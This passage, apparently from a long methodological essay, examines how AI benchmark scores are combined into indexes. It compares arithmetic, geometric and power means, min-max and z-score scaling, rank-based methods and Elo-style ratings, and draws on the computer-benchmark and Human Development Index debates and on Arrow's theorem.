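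A and B are so close that a small change in the weights reverses their order. B is 0.400 ahead of A on the quiz and 0.125 ahead on the parcels, but 0.500 behind on document ranking. If the quiz and the parcel test share the remaining weight equally, A leads once document ranking has more than 34.4% of the total, compared with 33.3% under equal weighting.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

In an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one test makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another test with the same weight, however low the second score already is. This offsetting is called compensation. A geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, limits compensation because raising a low score increases the mean more than raising a high one by the same amount.

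| | Quiz | Document ranking | Parcel weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| Model B | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.925 | 0.708 | 0.630 |
| Model C | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.447 |
| Model D | 0.214 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.318 |

B loses the lead because of its weak document ranking. The geometric mean also has exchange rates, but they differ between models because it depends on the percentage change in each rescaled score. One percentage point of quiz accuracy is worth 1.83 grams of RMSE for A and 1.17 grams for B. An extra 0.01 of NDCG is worth three percentage points of quiz accuracy for B and about 0.6 for A.

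A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. Suppose model E does the quiz and the document ranking perfectly but predicts the mean weight for every parcel. Its scores of 1, 1 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.667 and a geometric mean of 0. The geometric mean therefore ranks E below D, which scores no more than 0.4 on any task. An index builder can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. E's geometric mean is 0.10 with a floor of 0.001, 0.22 with a floor of 0.01, and 0.37 with a floor of 0.05, which is enough to beat D.

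Noise near the chance baseline has the same effect. On a test with 100 four-option questions, a guesser can easily get a rescaled score of 0.06 instead of 0 by luck. If E's weak test were like this, the same luck would raise E's geometric mean to 0.39. Negative scores cause another problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. A model with scores of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.8 would get a geometric mean of 0.20, while one with 0, 0 and 0.8 would get 0.

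### Scaling by the models in the table

Some indexes take their endpoints from the observed scores instead of the tests. Min-max scaling sets the worst observed score to 0 and the best to 1. Z-scores subtract the average of the observed scores and divide by their standard deviation. Both are convenient when nobody knows the baseline or the ceiling, but they make each model's index depend on which other models are in the table.

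Suppose we add a weak model, F, to A, B, C and D. F has a quiz accuracy of 0.45, an NDCG of 0.30 and an RMSE of 65 grams. A and B both beat it on every test.

| | Before F joins | After F joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, average of min-max scores | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| B, average of min-max scores | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| A, average of z-scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| B, average of z-scores | 0.59 | 0.98 |

With either method, A leads before F joins and B leads afterwards, although their raw scores haven't changed. F widens the observed range of NDCG from 0.35 to 0.56, so each point of NDCG counts for less and A's main advantage shrinks. Under min-max scaling, one percentage point of quiz accuracy counts as much as 0.007 of NDCG before F joins and 0.012 afterwards.

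Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, considers both methods unsuitable for comparisons over time, since new observations can change the mean, the spread and the extremes. Fixed reference values from outside the data avoid this problem, though he adds that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary. Chance baselines and measured ceilings are such values, and they are less arbitrary than most because they depend on the test, not on who has taken it.

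### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s. They timed computers on a set of programs, divided each time by a reference computer's time on the same program, and averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

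Suppose computer X runs two programs in 20 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's running-time ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 either way. In general, the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the choice of reference computer can't affect the comparison.

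Among averages with equal weights, only the geometric mean has this property. Let M be an average that does not depend on the order of its inputs, returns x when every input is x, and satisfies M(a₁b₁, a₂b₂, …) = M(a₁, a₂, …) × M(b₁, b₂, …). For three numbers, M(a, b, c), M(b, c, a) and M(c, a, b) are all equal, and their product is M(abc, abc, abc), which is abc. So M(a, b, c) is the cube root of abc. The same argument works for any number of inputs.

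Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He argued that a computer should be measured by the total time it takes to do a given amount of work. One of his examples compares a computer that runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds with another that runs them in 10 and 100. The two computers' times have the same geometric mean, but the first takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 110.

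Smith also used Fleming and Wallace's data, which include the times for X and Y above and for a third computer. If the first program makes up 60% of the workload, Y has the best weighted geometric mean of the three computers, at 23.0 seconds, but the worst weighted average time, at 38 seconds. Smith advised combining the results in seconds first and then dividing by the reference computer's result.

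Smith's argument works because seconds are a common unit that users care about, and the sum of the times is how long they have to wait. AI benchmarks rarely offer such a unit. If every benchmark recorded the hours of skilled work that a model had completed correctly, an index could add the hours. Quiz answers and grams of error can't be added this way, so most capability indexes can't follow Smith's advice. Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, tried to settle what he called a "war of means" with a framework for both analyzing workloads and comparing relative performance. A general capability index is closer to the second, because it has no specified workload.

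### Which averages are meaningful for which scales

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, asked a more general version of Fleming and Wallace's question, namely which ways of combining several variables give a ranking that stays the same under every permitted change of scale. They require the ranking to be continuous, so that tiny changes in the variables cannot cause jumps, and strongly monotonic, so that improving any one variable always improves the whole. The answer depends on which changes of scale are permitted.

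| Permitted changes of scale | Meaningful indexes |
|---|---|
| Each variable can change its unit and its zero separately | None |
| Each can change its zero separately, but all share one unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| All share one unit and one movable zero | Weighted arithmetic mean and some more complicated forms |
| Each has a true zero but can change its unit separately | Weighted geometric mean, for positive values |
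| All have a true zero and share one unit | Many, including every power mean |

A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. It is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Weighted power means are the only option in the last row if the ranking must also be separable, meaning a variable on which two cases are equal can't affect how they compare.

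The first row has one exception. If an improvement in a variable is allowed to leave the index unchanged, an index can follow a single variable and ignore the others, which Ebert and Welsch call a dictatorial ordering. No better index is possible when the variables are on different types of scale. Welsch gives the example of water quality indexes that combine temperature, whose zero is arbitrary, with the mass of a pollutant, which has a true zero. An index that combined raw Elo ratings with errors in grams would have the same defect, because the zero of the Elo scale is also arbitrary.

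In the four-model example, the raw error has a true zero and an arbitrary unit. If raw accuracy and NDCG also count as ratio scales, the weighted geometric mean is the only meaningful index, with the error as a divisor because lower is better. With equal weights, A's product is 0.60 × 0.86/36 = 0.0143 and B's is 0.88 × 0.51/26 = 0.0173. B ranks above A, and converting the error to kilograms doesn't change that order.

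Rescaling cancels physical units such as grams, so units no longer rule out either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. But if the rescaled scores are meant to measure ability, each mean has a further requirement. The arithmetic mean requires steps on different tests to be comparable amounts of capability, with the weights setting the rate of exchange between them. The geometric mean doesn't need comparable steps, but it needs a true zero, so a model at the chance baseline must have none of the ability. If both the zero and the step size on each test are conventions, there is no meaningful index. Neither requirement is met if accuracy gives only the order of abilities.

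The two means are therefore sensitive to different mistakes. Moving a test's ceiling multiplies every model's rescaled score on that test by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the geometric means. In the arithmetic mean, though, setting the quiz's ceiling to 1 instead of 0.95 was enough to put A ahead. Moving a baseline can reverse the geometric order. With the NDCG baseline at 0 instead of 0.30, B leads by 0.752 to 0.701. Someone who trusts the baselines more than the ceilings has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, as long as no rescaled score is close to zero.

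When the conditions fail, Welsch suggests computing several indexes and checking how far they agree. Three ways of scoring the parcel test (RMSE, R² and the logarithm of the error) and two kinds of mean give six indexes. All six rank A and B above C, and C above D. A ranks above B in four of the six, but that share depends on which indexes were chosen, so it can't be read as a two-thirds probability that A is better.

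### The Human Development Index

The longest public argument about such a choice concerns the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI), which combines scores from 0 to 1 for life expectancy, schooling and income. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when it became the geometric mean (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The change was meant to drop the assumption that the three are perfect substitutes.

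The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the exchange rates that came with the change. As he explained in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, any index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a monetary value on an extra year of life. In the old HDI, that value was about a tenth of a year's income in every country. The new value can be worked out from the formula. Income enters the HDI as a logarithm, so if a country has income y and life expectancy L, and the bottom of each scale is y₀ and L₀, one more year of life raises the geometric index by as much as extra income of

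y × ln(y/y₀) / (L − L₀)

The income that the index treats as equal to a year of life falls towards zero as income approaches the bottom of the scale. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 index, Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, put it at about 52 cents. The value is this low for the same reason that model E scored poorly. When one score is near zero, even a small gain on it has a large effect on the index, so a few cents of income can offset the loss of a year of life. Ravallion also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

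In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the HDI, defended the change against other critics who had used Ravallion's work to argue that it made Africa look worse. He answered that the soundness of the method matters, not who looks worse under it. He calculated that Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's with the new formula and would have been 64.1% with the old one. He also denied that the trade-offs were prices, arguing that the HDI measures capabilities and that income contributes far more to them in poor countries than in rich ones. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that the revision was sizeable for countries with a low HDI, and that the designers should reconsider what properties the index ought to have, especially its trade-offs.

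Rodríguez's answer explains why a dollar should count for more in a poor country, but not why a year of life should count for as little as 52 cents. A formula can reward balance for a good reason and still imply exchange rates that its designers would reject if they saw them. Anyone building an AI index can check for this by calculating the rates at several points on the scale, including points near zero.

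### AI indexes with hand-set weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean, multiplied by 100. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, gives each of four categories a weight of 25%. The last column of the table can be calculated from the weights and the number of tasks.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Index points for one more task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Uses Elo |
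| | AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 15% | 0.003, for accuracy |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 0.01 |

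Solving one more CritPt problem raises the index as much as 25 more correct answers on HLE-Diamond. A gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase raises it by 0.75, as much as 75 more correct HLE-Diamond answers.

Artificial Analysis has changed these weights several times. Version 4.0, in January 2026, also gave each category 25%. In June the company raised the agents category to 34% and cut the general category to 18%. In October it returned to equal weights and renamed the agents category "Knowledge Work".

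Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. The June weights would give the same scores a total of 27.2, and an equally weighted geometric mean would give 23.7. A model with a different mix of scores could move the other way. Shifts of this size can matter near the top of the table, where the three leading models scored 51, 49 and 48 on version 4.0, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

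The company's indexes for single professions have a clearer rationale. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights reflect how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. If each component were the share of tasks requiring that capability that a model completes, the weighted total would be the share of the field's tasks it can do, a common unit much like Smith's seconds. The finance index doesn't meet this condition because its largest component is AA-Briefcase, whose headline result is an Elo rating rather than a completion rate.

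*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known hand-weighted index for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The index covers ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the score "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage.

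The theory supports the list of domains more than it supports the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. Some of the resulting weights are hard to justify. Avoiding hallucinations counts for 4% of the total, the same as recognising speech. Quick reactions and fast pointer movements together count for about as much as all of science. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could be misleading. They recommend reporting all ten scores because a system that scored 90% but couldn't store long-term memories would be seriously impaired.

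Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting makes a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He proposes weights from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning, based mainly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in humans. These weights would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%. The higher scores are hard to reconcile with his own complaint that equal weights are too lenient on models that can't store memories. His scheme gives memory storage only 7%, so a complete failure there lowers a model's score less than it would under equal weights.

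Another index based on the same theory makes a much steeper trade-off between abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) rates models 0, 0.5 or 1 in five domains, then gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability and splits the other half evenly among four kinds of reasoning. One step in the sensorimotor domain therefore counts as much as four steps in reasoning. The ratings are ordinal, so averaging them also treats the step from 0 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 1.

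Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten equal weights but replaces the arithmetic mean. He argues that a mind is limited by its weakest faculties, so high scores elsewhere should not make up for a missing one. In a version of the scores where GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%.

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁶, and his result is consistent with scores written as fractions of 1. The same floor would give about 10% if the scores were written as percentages, and a floor of one percentage point would give 39%. For a hypothetical successor, he raises memory storage from 0% to 30%, which adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean to about 55%.

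Fourati prefers to average the power means over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This avoids relying on a single value of p, but the result still depends on the floor and on the chosen range of p. As support, he notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 and a percentage of AGI have no common unit, and a harder or easier reasoning test would have matched a different mean.

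## Combining ranks instead of scores

Averaging rescaled scores requires a chance baseline, a ceiling and a curve between them for every test. An index builder can avoid all three by recording only the order of the models on each test, because no increasing transformation of a metric changes that order. For example, RMSE and R² rank the four models identically, so the choice between them no longer matters, although it reversed A and B in the average. Such an index can also include Elo ratings, durations and sums of money, which have no ceiling.

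| | Quiz | Document ranking | Parcel weights | Mean rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1.67 | 7/9 |
| Model B | 1st | 4th | 1st | 2.00 | 6/9 |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 2.67 | 4/9 |
| Model D | 4th | 3rd | 4th | 3.67 | 1/9 |

### Four ways to combine ranks

Mean rank is the average of a model's positions. It gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a ballot places lower.

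Mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. Model A beats two of the other three models on the quiz, three on document ranking and two on the parcels, so its mean win rate is 7/9. With m models and no ties, the mean win rate equals (m − mean rank)/(m − 1), so it always puts the models in the same order as the mean rank.

Pairwise majority, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, compares the models two at a time. The model that is better on more benchmarks wins the pair. B beats each of A, C and D on two of the three benchmarks, so B comes first by this rule, although A has the better mean rank. A model that wins all its pairs is called a Condorcet winner.

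The Bradley–Terry model turns wins into ratings with the same formula as Elo, in which a model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. It chooses ratings that make every model's expected number of wins equal its actual number, whereas classic Elo updates the ratings after each contest. If each test counts as one contest between every pair of models, the example has 18 contests. With D fixed at 0, the fitted ratings are 258 for C, 404 for B and 481 for A. When every pair meets equally often, as here, the ratings always rank models by total wins, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. The fitted ratings give A a 61% chance of beating B, although A beat B on only one of the three tests.

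### How weaker models change the order

With only A and B in the table, B has a mean win rate of 2/3 and A has 1/3. Adding C brings both to 4/6, and adding D puts A ahead by 7/9 to 6/9. Neither A nor B has changed, but A gains on B because it beats C and D on every test and B does not. In Bradley–Terry ratings, the same additions move A from 120 points behind B to 77 points ahead.

This happens because a new model affects the comparison between A and B only on tests where it ranks between them. C and D both do so on document ranking, where A is on top, so each gives A one extra win. On the other two tests, C and D rank below both A and B. The weak model F, which reversed the order under min-max scaling and z-scores, doesn't change it here because A and B beat F on every test.

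This also makes the index easy to game. Suppose B's developer releases a smaller sibling, B-mini, with a quiz accuracy of 0.70, an NDCG of 0.40 and an RMSE of 30 grams. B beats B-mini on all three tests, but A beats it only on document ranking. Adding B-mini puts B ahead of A, 9/12 to 8/12.

Fitted ratings have the same weakness. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents, X, Y and Z, where X beats Y 55% of the time, Y beats Z 52%, and X beats Z 90%. Ratings fitted to these three agents give X about a 78% chance of beating Z, which is already too low. With ten copies of Y in the pool, the estimate falls to about 63%.

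There is a case for letting C and D count. Two models fall between A and B on document ranking and none does on the other tests, which is a hint that A's advantage is larger on document ranking. If the table held a random sample of all models, we could estimate the size of a gap in percentiles from the number of models in it. But developers release models in families, and the people who run leaderboards choose which ones to include, so a gap may be crowded for reasons unrelated to its size.

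Combining ranks still sets an exchange rate between metrics. One place on the quiz counts as much as one place on document ranking, and the other models in the table determine how many points of accuracy or NDCG a model needs to move up one place.

### Arrow's theorem with benchmarks as voters

No method based on rankings alone can avoid every such problem. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates his result for AI, with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. If there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all five of these conditions.

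| Condition | Meaning for an index | Methods that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Pairwise majority restricted to well-structured rankings |
| Coherent ranking | The result orders all the models, without cycles | Unrestricted pairwise majority |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | A model that is ahead of another on every benchmark is ahead overall | None of the methods here |
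| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two | Mean rank, mean win rate, Bradley–Terry |
| No dictator | No single benchmark always decides the order | Ranking by one benchmark alone |

Pairwise majority passes the independence test, since B beats A by two tests to one whatever else is in the table. But it can produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the formal logic questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The votes in this example come from three metrics for a single test.

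| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics, so majority rule does not yield a ranking.

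Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of models and metrics. Across the 198,702 cases they tested more systematically, pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Among cases with three metrics, the ranking was coherent every time if all three measured accuracy, and 81% of the time if one measured accuracy and the other two measured speed and length. Cycles are therefore mainly a danger for indexes that mix quite different goals.

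One way around Arrow's theorem is to use pairwise majority only where the rankings have enough structure to prevent cycles. The best-known structure is single-peakedness, which requires that the models can be arranged along a line so that each benchmark ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The four models meet this condition in the order B, A, C, D. The quiz and the parcel test peak at B, and document ranking peaks at A. With an odd number of benchmarks, pairwise majority then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. Here it ranks the models B, A, C, D.

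Gordienko and colleagues found such structure in only 4 of 80 cases on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Pairwise majority still gave a coherent ranking in 40 of the 80, and in another 21 it found a model that beat all the others. For the remaining 19, they suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This group left out at least one model in 18 of those cases.

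Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that take numerical utilities as inputs, as *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) explains. Test scores can serve as the utilities. With fixed baselines and ceilings, A averages 0.700 and B averages 0.708 whether or not C and D are in the table, so the arithmetic mean has the independence that the mean rank lacks. It also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator.

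Combining scores instead of ranks works only if scores on different benchmarks are comparable. Ebert and Welsch show that numerical scores alone are not enough, since no acceptable index exists if each variable's unit and zero can be changed independently of the others. Zhang and Hardt add that even when tests have similar scales, a point may be harder to gain on one than on another, so an average rewards progress on the easier test. An index must therefore either assume that points on different tests are comparable or let other models affect the result.

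### How much real rankings change

Zhang and Hardt tested for this problem in 11 benchmark suites that rank models by win rate. From each suite, they took the top 20% of models, ranked them, and searched for the set of weaker models whose inclusion would disturb that ranking most. In more than half of the suites, at least one top model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. In a suite that rates the aesthetics of AI-generated images, adding the weaker models reversed the order of 40% of all pairs of top models. These results are close to worst cases, because people don't choose the models on a leaderboard to disrupt its ranking. But the search was approximate, so a more disruptive set may exist.

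They also tested seven suites that average scores, replacing some of the correct labels in each task with random ones. If a share α of the labels is left unchanged, the expected gap between any two models on that task shrinks to α times its former size, which has the same effect as multiplying the task's weight by α.

| Suite | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
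|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

The measure of disagreement is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Zhang and Hardt conclude that more diverse suites are less stable. The correlation between disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The lower figure may partly reflect missing scores, which Zhang and Hardt filled in with estimates.

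They call the label noise an irrelevant change because it does not alter which model is better on a task. In an index, however, the weights are the exchange rates between tasks, and a ranking should respond when one task's weight falls to a hundredth of another's, as the search allowed. The OpenLLM results where no task could lose more than half its labels are more worrying, because the noise still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by 45% of the ranking. The experiment can't settle whether averages or win rates are more stable, because the two groups of suites faced different disturbances.

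Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, compared the two approaches on the same data and favoured ranks. They start from the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings from individual tasks. Finding it can take too long when there are many models, so they approximate it with the Borda count.

On GLUE, with 105 language systems and nine tasks, the Borda ranking and the ranking by mean score had a correlation of 0.92 and the same top three. On XTREME, with 15 systems, the correlation was 0.82, and the system with the third-best mean came sixth by Borda. When Colombo and colleagues recomputed both rankings from random subsets of the tasks, the Borda ranking changed less than the mean ranking. This shows that the Borda ranking depends less on which tasks are included, although it could still be wrong.

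More direct evidence comes from a simulation in which Colombo and colleagues knew the correct order of 20 systems and reversed it on some of 20 tasks. The mean went badly wrong once they had reversed the order on two to five tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were. A two-stage Borda count, which ranks the systems within each task and then across tasks, did as badly only after they had reversed it on ten or eleven. Ranks limit the damage a single task can do, which is an advantage if some benchmarks are faulty and nobody knows which.

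In the four-model example, the Borda count puts A first, but the Kemeny consensus it approximates puts B first. The order B, A, C, D disagrees with the three tests on three pairs in total, all on document ranking, while A, B, C, D disagrees on four. With four models there are only 24 possible orders, so there is no need to approximate.

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the results of eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. All nine put the same agent, Rainbow, first. Only A3C changed its position relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth, because it won many games outright but did poorly on others. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, GPT-4 came first under every rule. The choice of rule mattered mainly for models with uneven results, like B in the example.

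They also tested whether such rankings predict the results of other games. Using 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, they ranked the players on all but about 3,000 games and checked the rankings against the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents a player beats by pairwise majority, predicted the results best and clearly outperformed Elo, while the Borda count did worse than Elo. These results come from one game with human players and may not carry over to AI benchmarks, but few studies of ranking methods test predictions.

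Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a rule that returns probabilities instead of a fixed winner. It puts all the probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one, and near-copies of a model can't distort the result. For the cycle in formal logic, each of the three models would get a probability of one third. This describes the cycle accurately, but it doesn't supply the single number per model that an index is supposed to provide.

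### Instability from noise

Even with a fixed list of models, small errors can change ranks substantially. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3, so a little noise can move a model several places when scores are close. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) deals with a related bias, which is that the top model's score tends to overstate its ability because the model got there partly by luck. The paper proposes resampling the tasks many times and recording how often each model lands at each rank. Close ties are the hardest case because standard approximations can fail there.

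Resampling the three tests in the example puts A first by mean win rate in 19 of the 27 equally likely draws and B first in the other 8. Three tests are too few for these counts to be reliable, but the counts do show how weakly the results support ranking A first. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also focuses on ranks, and prefers confidence intervals for ranks to intervals for scores. It covers only one benchmark at a time and leaves combining the uncertainty from several to future work.

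Some rankings change little when the evaluation is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had AI judges compare ten models' answers with a baseline model's ten times. The judges sometimes changed their verdict on an individual answer, but no model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it. The main judge's top five contained the same models every time. Only models with nearly equal results swapped places, although the correlation between two runs fell as low as 0.69 for the least consistent judge.

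*DashArena* (2026) ranked eight models on their ability to build interactive data dashboards. Bradley–Terry ratings, average win rates and a statistical model with a different probability curve all gave the same order. Leaving out one topic at a time moved no model more than two places. However, all the tasks were of one kind, and Zhang and Hardt's results suggest that a suite is most stable when its tasks agree. A general capability index instead needs a suite that covers many different abilities.

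### HELM's use of win rates

HELM, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, did more than any other project to popularise the mean win rate for language models. Its founding paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, applied seven metrics to 16 core scenarios, or use cases. Zhang and Hardt say that HELM and similar suites moved to ranks because average scores had been criticised. Ranks have an obvious appeal for a suite that records toxicity and running time alongside accuracy.

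As expected, adding a model could also change the order of the others. Gordienko and colleagues took HELM's data for the 15 models with the best accuracy in high school world history and ranked them by accuracy, speed and answer length together. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it widened the gap between their speed ranks. Adding one model caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

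HELM's later leaderboards went back to averages. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports a mean score over seven benchmarks. The centre's leaderboard for long documents, released in September 2025, averages five raw metrics without rescaling them. GPT-4.1 leads on that leaderboard with 0.588, followed by four models between 0.519 and 0.530.

| | Mean score | Mean rank, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
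| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 4.0 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 3.8 |

Mean ranks calculated from the published scores keep GPT-4.1 in first place but move Llama 4 Maverick from fifth to second and GPT-4.1 mini from second to fifth. One cause is the summarisation task, on which the 11 models span only 0.066 points. Going from last to first on it would add 0.013 to a model's mean score, compared with 0.064 for one of the question-answering tasks. Ranking gives the two tasks equal weight. With 100 examples per task, though, the gaps between the four models in second to fifth place are too small to give much confidence in either order.

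An average lets anyone compare a new model with old ones without recalculating the old models' scores. HELM is no longer growing much, since it went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Gaps, progress and thresholds

Ranks don't measure the size of a lead. Suppose B's quiz accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.61 and its error on the parcels rises from 26 to 35 grams. B is still first on both tests and last on document ranking, so its mean win rate stays at 6/9, but its average rescaled score drops from 0.708 to 0.542.

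Mean ranks and win rates can't measure progress over time. If every model improved greatly but the order on each test stayed the same, these measures wouldn't change. A model's win rate also falls when stronger models are added, even though its ability hasn't changed. So a threshold such as a mean win rate of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any fixed level of ability, and a mediocre model could pass it if the others were weak.

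Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings contain distances, but these depend on the curve assumed for win probabilities. If one model beats another with probability p, the curve converts this into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. A different curve would give different distances for the same results. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution.

Suppose X beats Y in 95% of contests and Y beats Z in 95%. On the Elo curve, the two 19-to-1 odds multiply to 361 to 1, so Z should beat X once in 362 contests. On the normal curve, Z should win about once in 2,000. Only a large number of contests between X and Z could show which curve is more accurate, and the answer might differ from one kind of contest to another. So the agreement between the two curves in DashArena supports its order of the models but not the distances between them.

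No rating of this kind can represent a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues point out that if three models beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds for every contest.

Scores on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, use the Elo scale, whose unit is odds against other models. A forum post, *what is lmarena actually measuring*, complains that this unit isn't clearly indicated. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead measures how reliably voters prefer one model's answers, not how much better those answers are. A small improvement that voters nearly always notice therefore produces a larger lead than a major one that shows up in only a few conversations.

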